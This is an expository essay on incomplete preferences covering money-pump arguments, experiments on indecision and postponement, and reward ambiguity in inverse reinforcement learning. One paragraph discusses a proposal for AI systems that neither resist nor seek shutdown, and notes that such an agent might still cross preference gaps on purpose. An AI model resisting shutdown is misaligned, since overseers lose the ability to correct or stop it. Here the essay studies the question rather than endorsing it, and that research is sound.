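*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a formal rule with the same effect, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, a person considers which of the plans still open to her are acceptable by her present preferences. She may follow any of these plans unless she strictly preferred another acceptable plan that was open to her earlier. Someone who has moved to B finds both staying there and moving to A acceptable, but she does not move to A because that plan was already worse than staying in A+ when she set out.

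Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. He proves that agents with incomplete preferences who follow his rule are invulnerable, whether they make a new plan at each step or reason backwards from their later choices. He thinks the result follows immediately for agents who choose a plan at the start and keep to it.

The theorems also cover uncertainty, where chance affects which options the agent will have. For agents who keep making new plans, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event does not depend on what they intend to do after it. This assumption is unnecessary for agents who reason backwards, but they must follow the part of the rule that concerns earlier plans, because without it backward reasoning does not always prevent losses.

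He also assumes less about preferences than Thornley. He does not require transitivity, only that there are no cycles containing a strict preference, such as ranking $x$ at least as high as $y$, $y$ at least as high as $z$, and $z$ strictly above $x$. This is an advantage because transitivity may be hard to combine with incomplete preferences. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it respects the principle that nobody should rank an option below an alternative when the option never does worse. The paper accepts that incomplete preferences allow money pumps, but regards the pump against intransitive preferences as more serious.

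### The contract argument

A person with incomplete preferences might also miss an improvement. Suppose she lives in A and could move to B and from there to A+. If she moves only when she prefers the new place, she will never leave A. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such missed gains give any agent with incomplete preferences a reason to complete them. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, that nothing is wrong with an agent that refuses to trade in either direction.

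Their example is a pizza that two people, John and David, have to share. They have the following utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They get, say, three chances to exchange their pizza for another one chosen at random, and each can veto an exchange. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, because both of them do. But they cannot rank anchovy against either, since David likes it more than both and John likes it less than both. So mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are related in the same way as A, A+ and B. John vetoes an exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes an exchange of anchovy for pepperoni.

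Before the offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. John would promise not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would promise not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This may be a bad deal for David if there are many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and few to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. Each promise takes effect only with a certain probability, and John and David choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If this happens one time in ten, John's and David's expected utilities each rise by 0.1.

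Wentworth and Lorell think the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. The two pizza eaters could equally represent one person's concerns for freedom and for security. They consider such preferences unstable because the agent can do better by its own standards by committing to a more complete ranking. In their view, the agent has no reason to change its preferences only if a utility function can represent them. They present the argument as a sketch and say it assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

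Thornley replied in the comments that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. He suggests another, the Caprice Rule, which he names after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under this rule, an agent represented by several utility functions rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David foresee that they can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they will not keep the mushroom pizza, so they get the benefit of the contract without signing one.

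If they cannot see this, they may miss the pepperoni, but then they do not know that they have missed anything, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might give complete preferences to a short-sighted agent. But even the designer does not always gain. Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B, without knowing that one of the two will lead to something better. It is equally likely that choosing B would let it get A+ and that choosing A would let it get B+. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of missing an improvement is

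$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is. If the chance of getting A+ by way of B is 0.6 and the chance of getting B+ by way of A is 0.4, always choosing B reduces the chance of a miss to 0.4. It also means that the agent never ends up with A or B+, and its preferences do not say whether that is an improvement overall.

Wentworth answered that real agents can think ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered, a difficulty that small decision trees hide. Thornley responds by including this uncertainty in the options. Suppose someone who trades A for B has a 50 per cent chance of later being offered A+, and would accept it half the time. Trading A for B is then a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of A+ and a 75 per cent chance of B. If she prefers this lottery to A, she trades, and if she cannot rank them, neither choice is a sure loss.

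This answers the objection about ignorance only if she evaluates whole plans, including what she will do after each offer. John and David then have to agree in advance on when to accept anchovy and when to give it up, which is much like signing a contract.

### Whether the policy completes the ranking

One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that an agent following Thornley's rule would still complete its preferences, but more slowly, by adding a new preference every time it had to choose. Thornley accepted that choices can have this effect, but said the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also conceded that such an agent has no reason to resist completing its preferences, and called this an unsolved problem.

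Suppose a person following the blocking policy leaves A+ for B. She will now turn down every offer of A, just as if she preferred B to A. She can still go back to A+, because she has not turned down anything better, and from there she can return to B. An observer who watches her move between A+ and B and always refuse A might conclude that she has a complete ranking, in which she is indifferent between A+ and B and prefers both to A.

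Her choices once B+ is available show that she is not indifferent between A+ and B. If she were, she would prefer B+ to A+ and always choose it. But under the policy she may stay in A+, and if she does, she can no longer go to B but can still move between A+ and B+. Petersen uses the same comparison in the discussion of his post. Incomplete preferences explain her choices both from A, A+ and B and from A+, B and B+, whereas the complete ranking that fits the first set does not fit the second.

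So the policy fills in part of the ranking. Once she has turned down one version of A, she can no longer choose a worse one, even when the alternative is a B. But the best A and the best B she has met remain unranked against each other. Petersen proves a general result of this kind for his rule. He divides the options into classes so that a person can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many unexpected choices she faces, she can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. If the unexpected choices involve no new options, she loses none of her freedom to choose.

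For the case where she foresees all her choices, Petersen relies instead on a conceptual argument he developed with Eric Chen. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off for the water.

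In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that an agent that picks B over A+ today might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again, so its preferences are no more complete than before.

Wentworth's objection has some mathematical support. Suppose a person has one utility function for freedom and another for security, has finitely many plans, and can also choose between them at random. By a standard result in optimisation, any plan that no other plan beats on both functions maximises the expected value of some weighted average of the two. While she carries out such a plan, she therefore acts exactly like someone who has settled how to weigh freedom against security. Unlike that person, she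 could have picked a plan with other weights and may do so next time, but a single record of her behaviour cannot show this.

The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal, which prompted much of this debate. He hopes to design AI systems that neither resist nor seek shutdown, by giving them gaps between outcomes in which they shut down at different times. Wentworth thinks that, for this purpose, what the system does matters more than what it might have chosen at the outset. Another participant points out that an agent that starts with A and foresees a route through B to A+ will take it, and so cross the gap on purpose. Petersen agrees that his rule does not guarantee that an AI system will accept shutdown, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

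### Completeness as a demand of reason

Even if no money pump works, rationality might require complete preferences for some other reason. The economist Robert Aumann thought it did not. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Other axioms also describe people inaccurately, he wrote, but this one is hard to accept even as a standard for them. The paper develops a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming that people can compare every two alternatives.

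In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) also doubt that completeness is as basic to rationality as transitivity. They name Aumann and Michael Mandler among the economists who defend this position. Economists who treat preferences as dispositions to choose get completeness automatically, but they have to defend transitivity. Someone who takes B over A+, A over B, and A+ over A has chosen in a circle, although her judgements are consistent. A 2005 paper by Mandler has the phrase "rational intransitivity of choice" in its title.

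Giving up completeness may also change which other behaviour counts as irrational. People often choose differently when the same options are described differently, and decision theorists usually treat this as a mistake. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that this view presupposes complete preferences. If a person cannot rank A against B, she might choose A when the description emphasises freedom and B when it emphasises security, without either choice going against a preference.

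A practical objection to completeness is that nobody can form an opinion about every possible pair of options. Gustafsson replies that a person's preferences are complete as long as she would rank any two options if she compared them. He likens her to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum.

This shows that a limited mind can have complete preferences, but not that a reasonable procedure must always produce a ranking. The simplified version of ELECTRE III that Cailloux and Destercke describe is a definite procedure too, and it leaves some pairs unranked. That need not mean the procedure has failed, just as a working calculator gives no answer when someone divides by zero.

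## Evidence that people's preferences are incomplete

A single forced choice cannot show that a person's preferences are incomplete, because she has to pick something even when she cannot compare her options. Economists therefore look for patterns across many choices, or give people a way to avoid choosing.

Psychologists found early signs of incompleteness by asking for the same ranking in two ways. Cailloux and Destercke describe 1988 research by Amos Tversky and colleagues that compared direct choice with matching. In a matching task, a person might see option A's scores (8 for freedom, 3 for security) and option B's freedom score (3), then give the security score that would make B exactly as good as A. If she answers 9, she must prefer A, because B's actual security score is only 8. The two methods should give the same ranking, but the rankings differed systematically. Cailloux and Destercke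 take this as a sign that people have no clear preference between some options. They add that researchers can keep completeness by studying only one method, as Luce did when he defined his subject as choice and not judgement.

### Telling indecision from indifference

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief that preferences revealed by choices must be complete. Their test requires knowing every option a person would be willing to take from a menu, not just the one she ends up with. Someone who finds B incomparable with both A and A+ would answer as follows:

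| Menu | Options she would be willing to take |
|---|---|
| A, B | A, B |
| A+, B | A+, B |
| A, A+ | A+ |
| A, A+, B | A+, B |

These answers violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual consistency condition for choices. If a person is willing to take $x$ from some menu that contains $y$, the axiom requires her to be willing to take $x$ from every menu that contains both and from which she is willing to take $y$. She would take A when B is available, and she would take B from the menu of three, so she should also be willing to take A from that menu, but she isn't because it contains A+.

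Eliaz and Ok replace this axiom with a weaker one. Suppose that for *every* option $y$ a person accepts from a menu containing $x$, she also accepts $x$ from some menu containing $y$. The weaker axiom then requires her to accept $x$ from the original menu. She never accepts A when A+ is available, so she may reject A from the menu of three. Anyone who rejects an option only when the menu contains something she prefers will satisfy the weaker axiom, even if her preferences are incomplete.

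If she is indifferent between two options, she accepts both or neither whenever both are available, so accepting both from one menu but only one of them from another shows that she is indecisive. She is indecisive between A and B because she accepts both from the menu of two but only B from the menu of three. This is the small-improvement argument applied to choices instead of judgements.

The test is better at ruling out indifference than at establishing it. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) points out that any choices that fit a ranking with ties fit equally well if the person cannot compare the tied options. Eliaz and Ok avoid this ambiguity by assuming that if a person cannot compare two options, they rank some third option against one but not the other, as they rank A+ against A but not against B. According to *Regular preorders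 and behavioral indifference* (2016), this assumption does not further restrict the person's choices, so choices alone cannot refute it.

In everyday life we usually see only the option a person takes, not the others she would have accepted. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, therefore extend the test to people who choose differently on different occasions. They treat an option as acceptable to a person if she picks it at least some of the time. Suppose she picks B half the time against A+ and half the time against A, but always picks A+ over A. Indifference cannot explain this pattern, because B would have to be exactly as good as both A+ and A, and she prefers A+ to A. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it much more reasonable to conclude that she cannot compare B with either.

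This version of the test ignores how often a person picks an option, as long as she sometimes does. Someone who picks $x$ over $y$ 99 per cent of the time passes the test for indifference, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that she prefers $x$ and occasionally makes a mistake. A Boltzmann-rational person picks every option with positive probability, so she passes as indifferent between all of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid present the test only as a necessary condition. It works well for people who never make mistakes, but for everyone else an experimenter needs further evidence.

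### Letting people skip a comparison

An experimenter could ask people when they are unable to compare two options, but they would have little reason to answer carefully. Paying them based on their answers would give them a reason, but if the experimenter picks at random for anyone who says "I don't know", people who enjoy leaving things to chance may say it even when they can compare the options.

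Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to avoid both problems in an online experiment with over 1,300 participants. The 639 in the main sample compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid \$14 if the word was not a verb and \$2 if it was. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble above the other, rank both exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

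Nielsen and Rigotti paid participants for these answers only indirectly. They told participants that an algorithm would use the answers to predict which gamble they would prefer in a question they never saw, and that they might receive that gamble as a bonus. The algorithm ignored every "don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to rank gambles when the ranking reflected their preferences, and to answer "don't know" when a ranking might mislead the algorithm.

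Participants learned little about how the algorithm worked, so Nielsen and Rigotti can't prove that answering honestly was always in participants' best interest. But they got the same pattern of answers with two very different algorithms. When they asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent said the two were the same, and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know.

In the main sample, 39 per cent of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Those participants gave that answer an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and at most 17 times. "Don't know" made up only about 3 per cent of all answers.

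These answers differed from statements of indifference. Participants tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart. Their answers also mostly fitted the theory of incomplete preferences. If a person cannot compare gamble $p$ with gamble $r$, she should not prefer $r$ to a gamble that pays more than $p$ whatever the word is. When participants strictly ranked $r$ against a gamble that improved on $p$ in this way, they preferred the improved gamble 87 per cent of the time.

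Nielsen and Rigotti also asked whether the gaps came from imprecise beliefs or imprecise tastes. About half the participants (47 per cent) were unsure how likely a verb was, and 43 per cent of these declared at least one gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. In additional sessions, about 300 new participants knew the probability was one third or one half, and 37 per cent of them declared a gap. Most of the incompleteness therefore seems to come from tastes, particularly from people not knowing how much risk they want to take.

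Another 200 people faced harder comparisons, in which symbols replaced some of the payoffs. When both gambles paid \$14 in one case and different unknown amounts in the other, 36 per cent said they didn't know which they preferred. About half said so when the payoffs were long arithmetic expressions containing the unknown amounts. Overall, 76 per cent said they didn't know in at least one comparison, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the 39 per cent in simple gambles is a lower bound. But these participants didn't know exactly what they would be paid, and some may not have wanted to do the sums. The 76 per cent is therefore good evidence that people will say "I don't know" when they have a reason to, but weaker evidence of how incomplete their tastes are.

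### Forced choices and reversals

The main participants also compared the same pairs in a forced-choice version, where they had to rank one gamble above the other. Half of the comparisons involved one reference gamble and half involved another, and participants also compared the two reference gambles with each other. This let Nielsen and Rigotti check for cycles, such as preferring $p$ to the first reference gamble, the first to the second, and the second to $p$.

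Cycles appeared in 4.0 per cent of forced choices. When participants could also say "the same" or "don't know", the rate was 1.7 per cent counting only strict rankings, and 3.3 per cent including inconsistencies that involved ties. So forcing people to choose made them less consistent, but much of the difference disappears when inconsistencies involving ties are counted. Of the cycles in forced choices, 29 per cent included a pair that the same person had called equal or incomparable when free to do so, compared with 22 per cent of the consistent triples. Most cycles therefore involved only gambles that people had felt able to rank.

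Participants sometimes contradicted even their strict rankings. When forced to choose, they picked the gamble they had ranked lower in 14 per cent of the cases where they had freely ranked one above the other. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals "indirectly reveal" incomplete preferences that people are unaware of. On this reading, up to 98 per cent of participants would have incomplete preferences, since 95 per cent reversed themselves at least once and a few others reported incomplete preferences without reversing.

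But the 98 per cent counts anyone with a single reversal, and occasional errors would produce a similar figure. Suppose a person has complete preferences, strictly ranks 40 pairs, and picks the wrong gamble 5 per cent of the time when forced. The probability that she reverses at least one ranking is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

Errors of this size are plausible, because in pairs where one gamble paid more whatever the word was, participants failed to rank it higher 11 per cent of the time.

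Nielsen and Rigotti's best evidence for their reading is that the more people said they didn't know how to rank a pair, the more other people reversed their ranking of it, with correlations of about 0.8 for both reference gambles. This makes purely random slips an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out errors that are more common when two options are nearly equal in value, as the Boltzmann formula predicts. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from random choice in their data, so the 39 per cent figure is much safer than the 98 per cent figure.

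### Choosing at random

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) used a design in which people with complete preferences should choose in a specific pattern. Participants made 21 choices between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came up. They knew the mixture in one urn, which changed by five balls from each choice to the next. The mixture in the other urn was unknown but stayed the same. Participants could also say "I am indifferent between the two urns", and then a fair random device picked an urn for them.

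A person with complete preferences should use this option at most once. If she thinks the unknown urn is exactly as good as a 45 per cent chance of winning, she will prefer the known urn when its chance is higher than that and the unknown urn when the known urn's chance is lower. But if she can only say that her chance with the unknown urn is between 35 and 65 per cent, she can't rank the urns when the known chance is 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 per cent, so she may use the option five times.

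In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl asked participants to choose repeatedly between a lottery with known odds, which varied, and a bet on an urn with unknown contents. Participants could also leave the choice to a random device, and about half did so more than once. Separate lottery tasks showed that participants' insensitivity to small changes in probability was too weak to explain this. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because hardly anyone used the random device more than once when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn. The pattern persisted when the unknown urn offered a larger prize. Cettolin and Riedl attribute the behaviour to imprecise beliefs of the kind Bewley described.

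Some participants may instead have enjoyed leaving the decision to chance. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, Cettolin and Riedl concluded in 2019 that this was true of some people, while others randomised because their preferences were incomplete. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested whether people choose a random mixture of two lotteries because their choices are noisy, because they are uncertain about their own preferences, or because they prefer the mixture itself. Less than 15 per cent of observations fit a preference for the mixture itself.

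The result from the version with a sure payment seems to conflict with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that gaps are just as common when people know the probabilities. The two results are compatible if such gaps are rare. Someone who cannot compare 3 per cent of the pairs she sees will seldom use the option twice in a short list of choices, so Cettolin and Riedl's test would usually miss her. It is better at finding the wide gaps that come from not knowing what is in an urn.

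### Paying to postpone a choice

People who cannot compare two products often buy neither. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with nothing. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one.

They recreated this situation with five headsets that had similar prices but different features. In two experiments, participants saw every menu of two to five headsets. One group had to choose each time, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly selected menu. One in four won the headset they had chosen. In the second experiment, winners who had postponed their choice lost £0.50 of an £8 payment, and winners who changed an earlier choice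 lost £6.

According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35 per cent of the participants who could postpone did so. The choices this group made were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose every time. Most of the people who sometimes postponed behaved more like someone with incomplete preferences who chooses only when one option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise waits. Such a person would choose A+ over A but postpone whenever B was also available. People who postponed also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

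In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before the final choice, so postponing may have been a sensible way to learn more about them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed this possibility in the second experiment. Even then, a person might postpone because she has a ranking but needs time to work it out, as the epistemic view suggests. Postponement therefore shows that she is not ready to choose, but not whether she has a ranking.

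Gerasimou's experiment also distinguishes postponement from indifference. He showed 282 participants 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20 in total, and let them tick as many pairs as they liked. Half the participants could also postpone their choice. Everyone received a pair of gift cards and up to £2.40 in cash. Postponing reduced the cash to £2.10, and changing an earlier choice reduced it to £1.20. A participant who was indifferent between all the options had no reason to postpone, because she could tick them all, receive one at random and keep the full £2.40.

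After excluding nine people who always postponed or always ticked everything, Gerasimou found that 51 per cent of those who could postpone did so at least once. They postponed 12 per cent of the time with two options but 4 per cent with four, so they were not just overwhelmed by too many options. Of the 135 people who could postpone, 17 made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 5 of the 138 who always had to choose.

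Someone who postpones makes fewer choices and so has fewer chances to contradict herself. To check whether this explained the difference, Gerasimou simulated 10,000 people for each participant. Each simulated person chose at random from every menu where that participant had made a choice, and almost none were perfectly consistent. But participants did not postpone at random. If they postponed when they were most likely to make a mistake, they would be more consistent even if their preferences were complete.

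Gerasimou then looked for the ranking that best explained each person's 50 decisions. In the newest version of the study, Gerasimou (2026) reports that about 55 per cent of participants came close to fitting one of three models. Utility maximisation was the best explanation for 33 per cent, and one of two models with incomplete preferences was the best for 22 per cent. In the first incomplete model, which is the one behind Eliaz and Ok's test, a person accepts anything that no other option beats. In the second, she postpones unless one option is at least as good as all the others. The incomplete models have an advantage because six options allow 4,683 complete rankings with ties but more than 75,000 incomplete ones, and it is easier to find a close fit among more candidates. But the study may also miss some people with incomplete preferences, because they may have had no trouble comparing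 these particular gift cards.

### The case for forced choice

Estimates of how common incomplete preferences are depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti describe earlier experiments in which about 10 per cent of participants said they didn't know and let the experimenter choose, and another in which 87 per cent marked at least some choices as unsure. Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomise their own choices and found that between 50 and 75 per cent did so in a way that fits imprecise preferences. These figures are shares of people who showed some incompleteness, and a person with a few gaps in her preferences can still rank nearly everything else.

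Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices in simple experiments probably approximate people's underlying tastes fairly well, though allowing "don't know" gives cleaner data. Participants ranked about 97 per cent of the pairs or called them equal, and even those who said they could not rank some pairs said this in only about 7 per cent of their comparisons. When forced to choose, people repeated 86 per cent of their earlier strict rankings.

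Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that the difference in consistency between their two groups shrank during the experiment, which suggests that people who had to choose were working out their preferences as they went along. If so, forcing a choice may sometimes help a person form a preference, but an observer could then mistake the new preference for one the person had all along.

This defence is strongest for gambles with two small money prizes, which are among the easiest options to compare. Nielsen and Rigotti expect more gaps, and more inconsistent forced choices, when options differ in several ways. Gerasimou's participants postponed 12 per cent of their choices between two pairs of gift cards, and paid to do so, although the cards were worth the same amount and came from familiar shops. Emigrating involves much larger differences, and a person can't try it many times in quick succession.

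## Why different reward functions produce the same behaviour

Even if a person's preferences were complete and she always acted on them, an observer might be unable to work out her reward function, because two people can want different things and still do the same thing in every state. Watching them for longer does not solve this problem, which remains even when the observer knows their whole policies.

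An observer who knows the right behavioural model and the person's policy can rule out the reward functions that would have led to a different policy, but cannot choose between the rest. If $f(R)$ is the policy that the model assigns to the reward function $R$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are indistinguishable exactly when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. The model therefore groups reward functions by the policy it assigns to them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this grouping the model's "ambiguity". The reward function is identifiable if every group has one member, and partially identifiable if some groups have more.

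Ambiguity about the reward function is sometimes harmless. If an AI system only has to find the best policy, it can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the person's own. Skalse and Abate note that a system can imitate someone without getting her reasons right, but it must get them right if its purpose is to find out what she wants.

### Reward functions that fit an optimal policy

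*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the paper that introduced IRL, assumed that people never make mistakes and described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. One of these is always the function that is zero everywhere, because if no step has any reward, all policies have the same return and every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions like this "just silly", but they fit the data perfectly.

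Ng and Russell's condition is easiest to state when the reward depends only on the current state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix that would apply if she took action $a$ in every state. The values of the states under her policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. She gets the current state's reward whatever she does, so one action can be better than another only by leading to better states. Her policy is therefore optimal exactly when

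$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

holds in every state and for every action $a$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in this way.

In an environment with two states, a person can either "stay" in her current state or "move" to the other one, and the discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees that she always moves when she is in state 1 and always stays when she is in state 2. If the states have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then state 2 is worth $10 r_2$ to her and state 1 is worth $r_1 + 9 r_2$. Her behaviour is optimal if state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1, which simplifies to $r_2 \geq r_1$. Rewards of 0 and 1 satisfy this, as do 0 and 1,000, −5 and −4.9, and 0 and 0. The observer learns that she does not like state 1 better, but not how much she cares or whether she likes either state at all.

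### Potential shaping

Rewards can also depend on the action a person takes and the state it leads to, so that $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$. Such rewards allow a less obvious kind of ambiguity. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and define a new reward function

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

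At each step the person now also loses the potential of the state she was in and gains the discounted potential of the state she arrives in. This change is known as potential shaping. Over a whole history, the extra terms add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so the return falls by $\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the person does. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

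$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

All the actions available in a state lose the same amount of value, so the best action stays the same. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices do not change either, because they depend only on the differences between the actions' values.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied potential shaping as a tool for designers, who often add rewards as hints to help a system learn. Badly chosen hints can change what the system learns to do. Suppose the true reward in the two-state environment is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, and a designer adds 3 for every move from state 1 to state 2. Staying in state 2 for ever is worth 10, but repeatedly leaving and coming back is worth about 14.2, so the system learns to go back and forth.

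Potential shaping avoids this by penalising the return trip. If state 2 has a potential of 3⅓ and state 1 has a potential of 0, then arriving in state 2 still earns a bonus of 3, but leaving it brings a penalty of 3⅓, and each further step there brings a penalty of ⅓. Ng and colleagues proved that multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the only other change that never makes the wrong policy optimal, whatever the environment.

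Potential shaping is useful to a designer but a problem for an observer, who cannot tell which potentials are built into a person's rewards. For example, adding 1 to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of −10 when the discount factor is 0.9. Reward functions therefore have no natural zero, like von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Potential shaping leaves one arbitrary number for every state, however, while a utility function has only one arbitrary zero.

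### Liking a place or following a rule

In the two-state environment with a reward of 1 for staying in state 2, that state is worth 10 to a person who acts optimally, and state 1 is worth $0.9 \cdot 10 = 9$. Using these two values as the potentials gives the following rewards:

| State | Action | Leads to | True reward | True value of the action | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
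| 1 | move | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | move | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The true reward describes someone who likes being in state 2. The shaped reward looks like that of someone who follows a rule, "leave state 1 and remain in state 2", and doesn't value any outcome. Breaking the rule reduces her reward by 0.9 in state 1 and by 1.9 in state 2, and following it is worth 0 wherever she starts.

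No observer could tell these two people apart by watching them in this environment. If both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, both leave state 1 with probability 0.71 and stay in state 2 with probability 0.87. The rule-follower resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' shopper, whose utility function assigns value to exactly the purchases she made. Shaping by the optimal values can turn any reward function into a list of penalties for departing from the optimal policy.

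The difference would matter to someone who wanted to help, because starting in state 2 instead of state 1 is worth 1 to the person who likes state 2 but nothing to the rule-follower.

The choice of reward function also matters if the environment changes. Suppose the two actions swap their effects in state 1, so that "stay" now leads to state 2 and "move" leaves the person in state 1. Under the true reward, she should choose "stay", which is worth 9. But an AI system that has learned the shaped rewards in the table, as a function of the state and the action, still assigns −0.9 to "stay" in state 1 and 0 to "move". It will always choose "move" and so remain in state 1, which has a true value of 0.

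This failure occurs because the table attaches the penalty of 0.9 to the *action* "stay", whereas the formula for $R'$ attaches it to *remaining in state 1*, whatever the action is called. A system that used the formula after the swap would correctly choose "stay", so potential shaping alone does not cause the failure. In the original environment, choosing "stay" in state 1 and remaining there always went together, so the person's behaviour could not show which of them she minded.

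### The exact extent of the ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which reward functions lead to the same policy under three common behavioural models. Skalse and Abate later included these results in a wider theory. The results depend on the assumption that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the person's policy.

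The result for Boltzmann-rational people follows from what their choice probabilities reveal. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$, then for any two actions $a$ and $b$

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore calculate how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either is. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ lead to the same policy, their action values can differ only by some number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, so that $Q_2(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The value of each state, $V(s)$, which is the value of its best action, differs by the same number. The average reward of an action is its value minus the discounted value of the state $S'$ it leads to, so

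$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S')] = Q_2(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_2(S')] = \mathbb{E}[R_1(s,a,S') + \gamma\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s).$$

The average rewards therefore differ only by potential shaping. The two-state environment has four average rewards, but behaviour determines only two numbers, the differences of 0.9 and 1.9. The other two numbers, one for each state, remain unknown.

The equation constrains only the average reward for an action, so the reward can still vary with the state the action leads to. Skalse and colleagues call a change to this variation that preserves the average *S′-redistribution*. In the earlier example, a person in a small town can apply for jobs in a city and succeeds with probability 3/4. She has a reward of 0 for each year she applies. Someone else might gain 2 when an application succeeds and lose 6 when it fails. His average reward for applying is also $\tfrac{3}{4}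 \cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 6 = 0$, so if their other rewards are the same, he behaves exactly as she does, although he suffers far more from rejection.

S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to a step that never happens. In the original two-state environment, "stay" never takes the person from state 1 to state 2, so the reward for that step could be −0.9, 0 or any other number without affecting her behaviour. The failure after the swap came from this reward, which is implicitly −0.9 in the table but 0 under the formula for $R'$.

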